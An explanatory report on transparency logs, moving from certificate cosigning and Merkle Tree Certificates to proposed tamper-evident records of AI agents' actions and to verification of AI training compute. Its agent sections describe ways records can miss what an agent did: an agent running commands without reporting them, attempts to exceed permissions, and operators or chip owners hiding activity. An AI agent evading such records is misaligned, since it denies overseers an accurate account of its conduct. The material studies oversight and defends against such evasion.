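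TrustFabric then built the ArmoredWitness, a small dedicated device with open hardware and software. A custodian only has to plug it in. The device checks its own software at startup, and a public log records each update so that outsiders can discover malicious updates. According to the post, custodians around the world held 15 devices.

For the threshold, these 15 witnesses are closer to one than to 15, because they run the same software from the same team. The post describes TrustFabric as the single "reputational unit" behind the network. The custodians offer some protection, because somebody would notice a demand to hand over the devices, but a bad update could reach all of them. Google also operates the Go checksum database, so in that case the same company runs the log and develops the witnesses' software. TrustFabric wants more independent organisations to run witnesses, which would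 improve security more than adding devices of the same kind.

Witnesses have no effect unless the user's software checks for their signatures. Even without witnesses, the Go tools store the latest checkpoint each computer has received and require later ones to be consistent with it. This detects a change to the log's history on that computer, but a newly installed machine has no earlier checkpoint to compare. Cosignatures could protect it starting with its first download.

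Sigsum designed its logs around cosignatures from the start. A software publisher signs a release, submits the signature to a log, and distributes the release with an inclusion proof and a cosigned checkpoint. The installer can check all of it offline. Someone who steals the publisher's key can still sign a doctored release, but must put the signature in a log where the publisher can find it.

Geomys' *Witness Uptime Monitoring*, a service from the company behind the first static log, tests whether witnesses are working. It sends a witness the checkpoint of a single-entry test log and expects a fresh, valid signature in return. This can detect a witness that is offline or has the wrong time, but not one that would sign a conflicting history, because the test log never changes.

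### Merkle Tree Certificates

The largest planned use of cosignatures is in website certificates. The IETF is developing the design, and *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) is the July draft, written by people at Google, Apple, Cloudflare and Geomys.

In this design a CA issues a certificate by adding an entry to its own log:

1. The CA checks the applicant and adds an entry to its log.
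2. It signs a checkpoint, and also signs the root of a smaller tree that covers only the newest entries, which keeps the proofs short. These signatures make it responsible for every entry they cover.
3. It sends the new state to its cosigners, who check that the log has only grown and sign too.
4. It assembles the certificate from the entry, an inclusion proof and the signatures, and gives it to the website.

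Each round covers every certificate issued since the previous round, which avoids the overhead that Syta and colleagues expected from cosigning SCTs one by one. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that a CA the size of Let's Encrypt, with seven-day certificates and a round every two seconds, would have about 2,500 certificates per round and a proof of 384 bytes.

The saving matters because the smallest quantum-resistant signatures the draft considers take 2,420 bytes each. The draft also describes a second form of certificate that has no signatures. At intervals, perhaps hourly, the CA marks a checkpoint as a "landmark", and browser makers send its hashes to browsers in advance. A website can then send only an inclusion proof to a browser that has those hashes.

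| What the website sends | Signatures | Inclusion proof | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's design with quantum-safe signatures | 3 (7,260 bytes) | none | 7,260 bytes |
| New certificate with two cosignatures | 2 (4,840 bytes) | 384 bytes | 5,224 bytes |
| New certificate based on an hourly landmark | none | 736 bytes | 736 bytes |

A browser would store about 11 kilobytes of landmark hashes per CA. The browser would no longer receive the cosignatures behind a landmark, so it would depend on the browser maker to check them. Clements wrote that Chrome's servers will confirm that mirrors have copied a log before Chrome trusts the log's landmarks.

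The draft leaves each browser maker to decide which cosigners it trusts. An ordinary witness needs few resources but cannot tell whether the CA has published its entries. A CA could keep a consistent log and withhold entry 5,000 from everyone. Monitors would know that the entry was missing, and browsers could block its certificate by serial number, which contains the entry's position in the log. But browsers would do this only after the damage, which is why Chrome wants a mirror to sign.

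Chrome's planned two-signature rule requires the CA's signature and one from any of several mirrors, which is less than half of them. A dishonest CA could show one history to mirror A and another to mirror B, and both mirrors could sign honestly. Benjamin and colleagues therefore advise monitors to check every cosigner that any browser accepts. With three mirrors, users who need one mirror's signature and monitors who check all three share at least one mirror (1 + 3 − 3 = 1), so an attacker would have to corrupt both the CA and that mirror.

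Under the new design, a CA needs the help of one other organisation. The same is already true of a CA that runs its own log under today's requirement for SCTs from two logs, because it can supply one of the two SCTs itself. The new design also reduces work for monitors, which currently download the same certificate from several logs. All honest mirrors of a CA's log have the same contents, so a monitor can read one copy and compare the other mirrors' checkpoints with it.

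Clements invited organisations that already run a CA or log accepted by Chrome to take part in a test, provided that each also runs a mirror the other participants can use. Google's monitoring will check that entries stay available for at least 14 days after a certificate expires. That is a short time for investigators: the administrators of jabber.ru discovered the interception about twelve weeks after the last of the attacker's April certificates had expired. Under such a rule, they would have needed a service like crt.sh to have kept a copy of the entries.

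Google intends to start by admitting log operators that had a usable log in Chrome before 1 February 2026, so the first mirrors will come from the few organisations that run today's logs. The draft is unfinished, and its current version expires in January 2027.

### Comparison with a blockchain

Like a log, a blockchain links its entries with hashes so that later changes are detectable, but its participants must also agree on what to add next. Anyone can join Bitcoin, so proposing a block requires a lot of computation, which keeps anyone from taking over by creating thousands of fake participants. Syta and colleagues point out that a witness group would be vulnerable to the same attack if anyone could join it. Somebody therefore has to choose the witnesses, as browser makers now choose logs.

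A witnessed log has a single operator who decides what to add and in what order. The witnesses don't need to communicate with each other, and each stores only one checkpoint per log, while a full participant in a blockchain processes the whole history. A witnessed log therefore uses far fewer resources, but it stops if its operator does, whereas a blockchain can continue without any one participant.

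Witnessed logs also recover badly from mistakes. Suppose an operator restores its database from an old backup after a crash and starts adding different entries. If four of ten witnesses had already cosigned the lost entries, they will refuse the new history, and the remaining six cannot reach a threshold of seven. The operator has to close the log and start another. Bitcoin's participants regularly produce competing versions of the latest blocks and settle on the one that took the most computing work, so a recent entry can disappear. Users of a witnessed log can rely on an entry once enough witnesses have signed it.

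Blockchain participants can check more than witnesses do when everything they need is on the chain. For example, they can confirm that a payer owned the coins and had not already spent them. But the chain would not show whether Google had ordered a certificate for google.com, so a participant could not check that any better than a witness could.

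## Proposals for tamper-evident records of AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools, for example by sending mail, changing files or paying bills. If an agent does damage, the account of what happened usually comes from logs that its operator keeps and can edit. In 2026 several researchers and engineers proposed recording agents' actions in logs built like those for certificates. Most of these proposals are unreviewed preprints or individual drafts submitted to the IETF. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after six months. Two of the drafts build on a general-purpose design that the IETF has adopted.

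### A log for any signed statement

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) extends the idea of Certificate Transparency from certificates to signed statements of any kind. Its designers had software in mind, where a statement might be a list of components, a test result or a security advisory. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2025), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, compare the procedure to having a document notarised:

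1. An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service.
2. The service checks that the statement meets its policy, which might limit who can issue statements, and adds it to an append-only log.
3. The service returns a receipt, a signed proof that the statement is in the log.
4. Anyone who later relies on the statement checks the issuer's signature and the receipt.

If a company states in March that a known flaw does not affect its product and corrects itself in May, both statements stay in the log, so the company can't later claim to have warned its customers in March. Birkholz and colleagues don't want issuers to be able to "hide or shred the evidence when it becomes inconvenient later".

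Unlike an SCT, a receipt shows that the service recorded the statement, but it does not show that the statement is true. The service could also keep two versions of its log unless outsiders compare or cosign its checkpoints. The architecture leaves each industry to find a party that will refuse statements without receipts, as browsers refuse certificates without SCTs.

The IETF published the architecture in June 2026 as RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard, which is a firmer status than RFC 6962's experimental one. In August, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed a companion document on how programs communicate with a transparency service as being with the editors. The page also listed 39 related drafts and RFCs, including a draft on receipts for agent sessions.

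### Four designs for agents

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) applies the SCITT architecture to AI agents, with the agent's operator as the issuer. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) argues that people are entitled to a complete record of what agents do on their own computers, and presents PunkGo, a program that keeps one. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a program that decides whether to allow each request to an AI system and records the decision. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) presents a design for recording the messages between AI agents and the machines they command, such as factory robots, so that investigators can work out who was responsible for an accident.

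| Proposal | Who writes the record | When | Who holds it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emirdag | The agent's operator | After the action | An independent custodian | Auditors, regulators, insurers, business partners |
| Zhang | PunkGo, from what the agent reports | After the agent has run a command | The user, on the same computer | The user, or anyone who receives an exported proof |
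| Beshane | The program that allows or refuses requests | Before it returns its decision | The operator; the caller can keep a receipt | An auditor who has the signing key's public half from another source |
| Du and Chen | Each agent signs its own messages | When it sends them | A recorder with several copies | Any party that holds the published root |

Emirdag's draft covers "material" actions, such as payments, contracts, access to regulated data, and decisions that affect people's rights. The operator produces one record for each, with hashes of the agent's input and output, a list of the tools it used, and the time. The operator numbers the records and links each to the one before:

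```
chain hash = SHA-256(hash of this record || previous chain hash
                     || time of the action || agent's identifier)
```

If the operator later alters record 5, the chain hashes of that record and every record after it change. The custodian already holds the originals and has signed a receipt for each, so the altered version doesn't match. Emirdag describes the chain hash in a receipt as equivalent to a Merkle inclusion proof, but the chain hash takes more computation to check. To confirm that record 5 still belongs to a chain of a million records, a verifier has to recompute every later link, whereas a Merkle proof would need 20 hashes.

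The operator can replace each private detail with its hash before signing. The draft does not provide for a salt, a random string added before hashing, so people with access to the records could guess some of the values. For example, the first six digits of a 16-digit payment card number can identify the bank, and the last is a check digit. Someone who knows the bank has a billion possibilities left, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in minutes.

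*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format that keeps the full text of a conversation, including the user's prompts, the model's replies, tool calls and their results, and the model's written reasoning where available. Its first goal is to assure readers that the record matches the actual conversation. A signature alone can't do that, so the draft suggests using chips that attest which software made the recording.

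### What the tests measured

The three preprints report tests, but neither draft does. Zhang changed an event directly in PunkGo's database, and the event's hash no longer matched the log. In another test, Zhang submitted 20 actions, five of them outside the agent's permissions. PunkGo logged the 15 permitted actions and refused the other five. By design, it kept no record of the refused actions, although an investigator would probably want to know that an agent had tried to exceed its permissions. PunkGo typically recorded an action in 1.3 milliseconds or less and handled about 400 actions a second, which is enough for one person's agents. But the design does not yet scale well, and Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 entries as impractical.

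Du and Chen tested how accurately their system, Audita, assigned responsibility for faults they introduced into groups of language models solving school mathematics problems together. They compared the degree of responsibility that each method gave each agent, from zero to one, with the correct degree. The average error was 0.589 for a language model that read the transcript and named a culprit, 0.159 for the version of Audita that had no access to the correct answers, and 0.223 for the strongest competing method, which uses a formula from game theory for dividing gains.

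In simulated factory accidents, Audita assigned responsibility without error. It held nobody responsible in 300 accidents that nobody had caused, while the language-model judges named someone every time, even though their instructions allowed the answer "none". The correct answers rest on the same formal definition of causation that Audita applies, so these results show that the program applies the definition correctly, but not whether an insurer or a court would accept it. In a test more relevant to the record, Audita excluded forged messages because they had no valid signatures, and its findings stayed the same.

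### The gap between an action and its record

Zhang compares PunkGo, which records what agents claim to have done, with a certificate log, which records certificates without judging them. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a certificate log contains the certificates themselves, and browsers that require evidence of logging reject unlogged ones. A PunkGo entry only describes an action, which has effects whether or not anyone records it.

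Events between an action and the moment its record reaches an outsider can change what the record contains. Beshane studied the first part of this interval, before the record is safely on disk. If a program answers a request and writes the record later, a crash in between leaves no record of the answer. Beshane's program can work in three ways. It can return a receipt once it has handed the record to the operating system, with a warning that the record may not survive a crash, or it can wait until the computer reports the record as stored, using either of two storage commands.

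| Mode | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Decision without a record | 0.9 microseconds | 1,717,597 |
| Receipt before storage | 142 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Receipt after storage (two commands) | 16 milliseconds | 240 and 244 |

These figures come from one laptop-class chip running four parallel workers. Waiting for storage cut the number of requests handled by a factor of about 112, and adding workers did not help because the program writes its records strictly in order. A 16-millisecond delay is small compared with the seconds a language model often takes to answer, but a busy service would need several separate logs. Beshane built this version to replace an earlier one, described in a published paper whose performance claims the released program did not reproduce.

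An operator or intruder can change a record stored on the operator's disk. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) addresses this by publishing a hash of the log on a public blockchain at intervals. An intruder who takes over the machine can then rewrite, without detection, only what the agent has done since the last publication. At one action per second, publishing after every 10 actions leaves 10 seconds exposed, and publishing after every 1,000 leaves about 17 minutes. The researchers estimated that publishing hashes for 100,000 actions on a low-cost network would cost $22.95 at the shorter interval and $0.23 at the longer one.

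Their tests also showed why the outside copy matters. With a simple hash chain, the checking program detected edits and deletions at nine of ten positions in the log. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry could reveal them. It could not detect a second, complete version of the log until it had a published hash to compare it with.

Emirdag sets a five-minute limit, but it covers only the time between the operator's software capturing an action and the operator submitting the record. The operator supplies both the capture time and the time of the action, and the draft sets no maximum interval between them. An operator could spend a week revising an awkward record, then submit it with both times set to the day of submission. The operator does not control the time on the custodian's receipt, which shows when the record arrived.

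### Omitted and invented entries

Emirdag argues that a missing sequence number would expose a suppressed record even if an intruder controlled the software that captures actions. This works if someone removes the record after it has a number. But if the software never records an action, the next one gets the number it would have had, and no gap appears. DigiNotar's signed logs had the same weakness.

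To protect against invented records, the draft requires the operator to keep its signing key in a hardware security module separate from the capture software. The module would still sign whatever compromised software sent it, as DigiNotar's did. Emirdag acknowledges that an operator and a custodian who work together can omit, change or invent records without the custodian's receipts revealing it.

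Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Their recorder sits between the agent and its tools, so it does not record actions that take another route. PunkGo has a similar limit, because the agent runs a command itself and then reports the result. Zhang's claim that the log is complete covers only the permitted actions that agents submit to PunkGo, and an agent that runs a command without reporting it leaves no entry. The computer's owner can also stop PunkGo, edit its database and rebuild the Merkle tree. The log may well help owners find out what their agents did, but it gives little assurance to someone who distrusts the owner and does not already hold a copy of the tree's root.

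Records can be incomplete without any dishonesty. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) reports that a recording system captured every expected model and tool call in its tests. But the system's completeness was only 0.652 out of 1 when measured against all the kinds of evidence that the ten test scenarios called for, because it did not yet capture some types of event. The paper also acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check would detect.

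### One record or two

The service that an agent acts on often keeps its own record. For example, if a company runs an agent to pay its suppliers through a bank, the company and the bank each keep a record of the payments.

| What happens | Operator's record alone | Bank's record alone | Both compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator omits a payment | Looks complete | Shows the payment | They differ |
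| The operator invents a payment | Looks genuine | Shows no such payment | They differ |
| The bank changes the amount it was told to pay | Shows the original amount | Looks genuine | They differ |
| The operator invents a manager's approval | Looks genuine | Shows nothing about approval | They agree on the payment |
| Both omit a payment | Looks complete | Looks complete | They agree |

The bank records each instruction as it arrives, so the operator cannot edit it first. But the bank sees only the company's account, the amount and the recipient. It does not know which of the company's agents sent the instruction, what the agent read beforehand, or whether a manager approved. Only the operator can record those things, so comparing its records with the bank's does not help verify them.

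The bank also has its own interests, especially if it made the mistake. A service that an agent has broken into may have lost control of its logs, as DigiNotar did. DigiNotar's most useful evidence combined its own list of serial numbers with the numbers that outside browsers sent for checking.

To compare two records, an auditor needs access to both and a way to match their entries. Emirdag's format has a field for reference numbers from outside systems, such as a payment reference, but the operator may leave it empty. The draft does not require the bank to submit a record.

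Du and Chen's Audita comes closest to a two-sided record. An agent that acts on a message cites the message's hash in its own signed message, and the recorder keeps delivery receipts. If someone deletes a planner's order to a robot arm, the arm's reply still cites it, so Audita lists the order as missing, identifies its author and gives a wider range for each party's possible responsibility. This works only for messages sent through the recorded channel, because agents that influence each other in other ways leave no message to cite.

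Genuine messages can also mislead. An insider could program an agent to send a harmful command only if a particular colleague had sent a message, and to cite that message. The colleague's message would then be a real cause of the harm. Du and Chen accept that no record can prevent this. Audita therefore separates causing harm from breaching a duty, and finds an agent culpable only if its own recorded conduct broke a rule set in advance.

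A bank could close the gap by refusing any payment instruction that arrives without a log's receipt, much as browsers do for certificates. The operator would then have to log each intended payment before making it, as Beshane's program records its decision before returning it, and could not decide afterward what to record. Emirdag's records describe finished actions, so that design would need an additional entry for the intention. The bank may also have no reason to turn away a paying customer unless a regulator or an insurer demands it.

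### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Several of the proposals cite the European Union's AI Act as a reason for tamper-evident records. Article 12 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used for credit scoring. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele quote its requirement that these systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. For certain biometric identification systems, the logs must include the time of each use and the people who verified the results. Article 19 requires logs to be kept for at least six months.

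Emirdag summarises Article 12 as "tamper-resistant logging", which goes beyond its wording. The article does not mention hashes, signatures, append-only storage or an independent custodian, and a system that wrote its events to an ordinary database could satisfy the text. Emirdag adds that the comparison with the Act is illustrative and not a legal interpretation. Bindschaedler and colleagues say more accurately that the article requires automatic recording but does not prescribe cryptographic tamper evidence.

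Birkholz, Heldt and Steele contradict themselves about which frameworks require some protection against unauthorised changes to logs. They write that all the frameworks they examined do, but the table under that claim lists only four, and the AI Act is not one of them. Elsewhere they match their signed record to Article 19 of the Act, which covers keeping logs.

An authority that receives logs after an accident cannot trace what happened if the operator has rewritten them, and traceability is the article's stated purpose. This is a practical argument for going further than the text, and regulators or technical standards bodies could ask for tamper evidence later. Even then, the duty would not cover every agent, because many, such as one that edits a company's software, may fall outside the high-risk categories.

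The dates in the proposals also do not match current law. Zhang gave 2 August 2026 as the start of the duties for high-risk AI, and Du and Chen described the logging obligation as already in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, and the later one to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

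## Proposals for verifiable records of computing power

An AI agent can act through a channel that nobody records. The computing power behind AI is in one respect easier to count than such actions, because it comes from physical chips that somebody has to make, sell and plug in. A full record would show which chips exist, where they are, who used them, for how long, and what they ran.

Such records would mainly be used to check compliance with rules on large training runs, in which thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months to produce one model. A government might require companies to report these runs. Two rival countries might agree to limit them, and each would want evidence that the other was not training a model in secret. These records are still proposals, but some phones already check one of the four facts, what a server is running, before sending private data to an AI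 service.

### How an iPhone chooses a server

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service, introduced in 2024, that handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. The model on the server has to process the request unencrypted, so the user needs to know what else the server's software does with it. A cloud company can promise not to keep the data, but outsiders normally cannot confirm this, and a later software update could accidentally break the promise.

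Apple's approach relies on attestation, a chip's signed statement of which software the server is running. The server's security chip hashes the software as it loads and signs these hashes, called measurements, with a key that cannot leave the chip. Anyone who has a certificate for that key can check the signature. The measurements identify the software exactly but do not show whether it is safe, so someone still has to examine the software.

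A request goes through these steps:

1. Apple adds the measurements of each software release to a public append-only log.
2. The phone asks for available servers. The request does not identify the user, and a relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address. Apple's load balancer, which distributes the work, replies with a small group of servers.
3. The phone checks each server's certificate and compares the server's attested measurements with the log.
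4. It encrypts the request so that only servers that passed both checks can read it.
5. One of those servers runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

The phone enforces the logging requirement. If an engineer installed altered software on a server, the software's measurements would not match any log entry, and phones would send the server no data unless Apple added those measurements to the log. Chrome similarly refuses certificates without SCTs, but the phone's rule is easier to apply because Apple makes both the phone and the servers.

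Apple issues a server's certificate only after inspecting the hardware. It takes high-resolution images of the components during manufacture, seals the server, and checks it again at the data centre while an outside observer watches.

### Who checks Apple's log

A log of hashes is useful only if outsiders can get the software that was hashed. Apple promised to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if a relevant update is available. Phones could therefore accept a release for up to three months before outsiders could examine it.

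Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that run on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Researchers can use them to list the releases, check that the log is consistent, and download and run the software. Apple also pays for reports of serious flaws. Anyone with such a Mac can therefore act as a monitor, but Apple's design post names no organisation that does so and no witnesses that cosign the log.

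Apple commissions outside audits and has published a report every quarter since July 2025. Apple says the audits cover how it sets up its servers, keeps verifying them and protects the information on them. The auditor gives no opinion on the AI services.

Apple writes the servers' software, publishes the log and makes the phones that check it. Yandex similarly controlled both a log and a browser. In principle Apple could create a split view, in which only one phone's version of the log includes a doctored release. The anonymous routing makes this harder, because the load balancer doesn't know whose request it is handling and so can't send a chosen person to a chosen server. But Apple also writes the phone's software and could remove the check in an update.

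In 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, where it runs on NVIDIA chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service, meant to prevent anyone from adding a tampered machine. The ledger records which chips exist, but only for this service, and the announcement does not specify whether outsiders can read it. Apple also requires attestation to rely on at least two independent chip vendors for components that could leak user data. It planned to phase in all the protections during a summer preview.

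### Similar systems at Meta and Google

WhatsApp users can ask an AI model to summarise unread messages. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), the phone checks the server's attestation, as an iPhone does, but requires a signature from Cloudflare showing that Cloudflare has logged the software. *Public Report* (2025), a review by the security company NCC Group, also names Cloudflare as the keeper of the logs.

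Having Cloudflare hold Meta's log avoids the concentration at Apple, but the log is technically weaker than a certificate log. A footnote in Meta's paper describes it as "a simple log" without a Merkle tree, so readers cannot check inclusion or consistency proofs and depend more on Cloudflare's honesty. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the system in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), which lists this reliance on one honest party among 28 findings, in the mildest category. The review also found that outsiders could not rebuild the server's software images from source to confirm that they matched, and rated this problem as high severity.

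Besides programs, Meta logs hashes of its AI models and of their system prompts (the standing instructions the models receive), but keeps the contents private. The hashes let an outsider see that Meta changed a model, and later check whether a model Meta hands over is the one it logged. Meta also logs the identities of the processors allowed to serve users, much as Apple does in its hardware ledger.

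In Google's Private AI Compute, which serves Pixel phones, Google's own systems check the servers. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) summarises a review on which ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days in total. Google publishes hashes of the service's programs in a ledger, but the phone does not check the server against it. The phone encrypts its request with a public key built into its software. Google's key store holds the matching private key and decrypts only for a server with an authorisation token. Borg Prime, the system that manages tasks across Google's network, issues the token after checking the server's attestation.

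Anderson and colleagues concluded that this gives users strong protection against a rogue employee, but that users' data could be exposed if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". They considered this unavoidable because Google also designs the chips. Their review of the ledger, which was not exhaustive, found that a tool for checking entries repeated whatever text it received, so an attacker might have made a false entry appear valid. Google said it had fixed this. It also plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. Its technical brief describes the first outside review as a starting point for wider verification, but gives no date.

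All three companies record which software may handle private data. None of these records would show how much computing the companies do, because the same log entry covers one server or a hundred thousand, and a phone checks only the servers that receive its own requests. Training runs don't handle requests that a phone could withhold, so someone else has to check them.

### Hashes of a model in training

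Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed giving part of that job to the chips. During training, a model exists as billions of numbers, called weights, that change with every step. Anyone who knows the data, the settings and the order of the steps can retrace how the weights came about, at least approximately. The scheme uses this to tie a chip's memory to a particular training run:

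1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software pauses its work, copies the portion of the weights in its memory and hashes it. If the moments were predictable, the owner could swap in other weights beforehand.
2. The chip stores the hash, or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
3. The owner keeps the copied weights and a transcript of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
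4. Inspectors choose chips at random. They check the serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
5. For every hash, the owner has to supply a transcript that leads to those weights. Owner and inspectors then check together, by a method that keeps the data secret, that it would have done so.

The hash is a commitment, so the owner cannot later claim that the chip held a different model. If the chip sends its hashes to a server, it cannot resume work until the server acknowledges receipt, so the chip itself would prevent a run from continuing without a record.

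Inspectors need to check only a sample of chips. If a share *q* of an owner's chips holds evidence of a forbidden run, the chance that *n* random inspections all miss it is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Suppose the run takes 1.27 × 10^26 operations over a year on chips that perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of NVIDIA's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. The run then needs about 4,030 chips, which is 4 per cent of the stock if the owner has 100,000. Each chip saves a hash every ten days on average, so about 95 per cent of the chips used in the run will have saved one within a month, and *q* is about 3.8 per cent. After 60 inspections spread over the year, the chance of having missed the run is just under 10 per cent.

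Smaller runs are much harder to catch. Google's 2022 model PaLM took 2.56 × 10^24 operations, which 82 such chips could perform in a year. By the same method, Shavit calculated that finding a run of that size among 100,000 chips would take about 2,980 inspections a year. The method guarantees detection only of runs at least twice the permitted size, because weights saved in the first half of such a run look like those of a permitted run.

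Shavit assumed ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Finding any run of 10^25 operations within a month of its end would then take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, or 232 inspectors checking a thousand chips each. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

These estimates assume that the most capable models will continue to need large numbers of specialised chips and that every chip has the necessary security features, which many chips already sold lacked. Some chips would have to be exempt, because the built-in software cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit presented the scheme as a high-level design that depended on solving several open problems, including how to recognise a forged transcript.

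### Evidence from chips, sensors and staff

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND that had not been formally peer reviewed, proposed six largely independent sources of evidence about how chips are used. Verifiers must confirm that declared uses are accurate and that no undeclared uses exist, whether in known data centres or on chips that nobody knows about. The paper drew on 18 expert interviews and covered only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

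| Source | What it would reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Which programs, models and data the chips used | Unsolved technical problems and suppliers that one side may not trust; older chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the connections between chips | The data that the chips exchange | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | How much work the chips did | Needs separate trusted computers for analysis |
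| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know | Depends on how many people are in on the violation, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in their accounts | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Hard for other countries to check |

The researchers judged that the three methods based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. They expected the technical methods to remain open to circumvention until research and infrastructure had advanced substantially. Unsolved problems included detecting false accounts of what a group of chips ran and estimating the amount of computing from power readings.

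They also warned that a system that can disable chips, as in the version of Shavit's scheme where the chip waits for a server, could concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls it. Baker and colleagues suggested requiring several parties to approve before chips are disabled.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identified data centre inspections as a measure that could start immediately. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none left. This needs no new technology, but governments and companies would have to let the inspectors in, which may be politically difficult. Inspections can show that chips are present without showing what they ran.

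### Adding up a data centre's work

An inspector who has counted the chips can estimate how much work they did and compare it with what the owner declares. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips rated at 10^15 operations per second, and over 90 days they work at 40 per cent of that speed on average:

```
100,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 0.40
    × 90 days × 86,400 seconds per day  =  3.1 × 10^26 operations
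```

If the only declared training run took 10^26 operations, 2.1 × 10^26 remain unexplained, about two thirds of the total. These might come from a second training run or from ordinary use of finished models, and the owner still has to account for them to the inspector.

The inspector needs reliable figures for both the number of chips and their use. If a cloud company rents chips to a customer, each can give a separate account of how they were used. The company could record the customer's name, the chips' serial numbers, the dates and the average use. The customer could record the number of operations in each training run and a hash of the finished model. Both could submit these records to a SCITT service with a log that witnesses cosign, so neither could later change its figures unnoticed to match the other's. Salted hashes would keep the details private until an inspection.

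Suppose the customer carries out the declared run and a secret one, which together account for all the work.

| What the parties do | Cloud company's total | Customer's total | Registered chips | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both record everything | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 100,000 | Totals match |
| The customer omits the secret run | 3.1 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 100,000 | 2.1 × 10^26 missing from the customer's record |
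| Both omit it and report idle chips | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 100,000 | Totals match, with average use of only 13 per cent |
| Both omit it, and the cloud company registers only some of its chips | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 32,150 | Totals match, with average use of 40 per cent |

When only the customer cheats, the two records differ, because the cloud company charges for the chips and so has a commercial reason to record the full amount. If the customer and the company cooperate, their records match, and the only oddity is that expensive chips appear to have stood idle most of the time. A power meter could test whether the chips were idle, if someone other than the owner could trust its readings.

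Even when measurements are honest, their margin of error could let someone hide a training run. In this example, an error of five percentage points in estimated average use amounts to 3.9 × 10^25 operations, enough for a run fifteen times the size of PaLM's. Verifiers would need sensors and models of chip behaviour precise enough to narrow that margin, or they would have to limit their rules to larger runs.

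Some AI developers own their chips, so no customer keeps a second record of how the chips are used. Google, for example, runs its Gemini models on chips it designs. In such cases, an inspector would need a record from another source, such as the electricity supplier or the sensors that Baker and colleagues proposed.

### Chips that nobody registered

The last row of the table is the most troublesome. The cloud company leaves 67,850 chips off the register, and the 32,150 it does list could have done the declared run at a normal rate of use. Every total agrees, and power readings from the registered chips would agree too if the hidden ones were on a separate supply. Tamper-evident logs and honest witnesses would not help, because nobody altered an entry.

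A website operator with an unlogged certificate eventually has to show it to a browser, which can refuse it, but the owner of a hidden chip never has to show the chip to anyone. The model it helps to train might appear in public later, but the owner can copy the finished weights without leaving a trace and, as Shavit noted, run some models on consumer hardware.

The best outside record of a chip is made before its owner receives it. Few companies make the most advanced chips, so Shavit proposed registering the chips where they are made and tracking them through each sale. An inspector could then compare the manufacturer's list of shipments with the cloud company's list of installed chips. In the example, 67,850 serial numbers would appear on the manufacturer's list but not on the cloud company's. Random inspections would then check that the registered owner still had its chips and had not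 secretly resold them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also preferred tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, a method it considered less reliable. It expected anyone evading a ban on large training runs to spread the training over many small sites, but its own rules might exempt sites with few chips. The hidden chips in the example could be split among 68 sites with about 1,000 each. Rules that exempted sites of that size would need a way to detect that one buyer was behind them all.

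By 2023, manufacturers had also sold hundreds of thousands of chips, and governments might not be able to find many of them. According to Shavit, these chips and less efficient training on consumer hardware set a minimum size below which the system could not reliably detect a training run.

### When the owner can open the chip

Attestation depends on a key that stays secret inside a chip. Shavit reported that hardware security specialists generally believe someone with unlimited physical access can undermine this protection. He proposed inspections as a defence. Most physical attacks damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide, so an owner who tampered with many chips would risk having one of them chosen for inspection.

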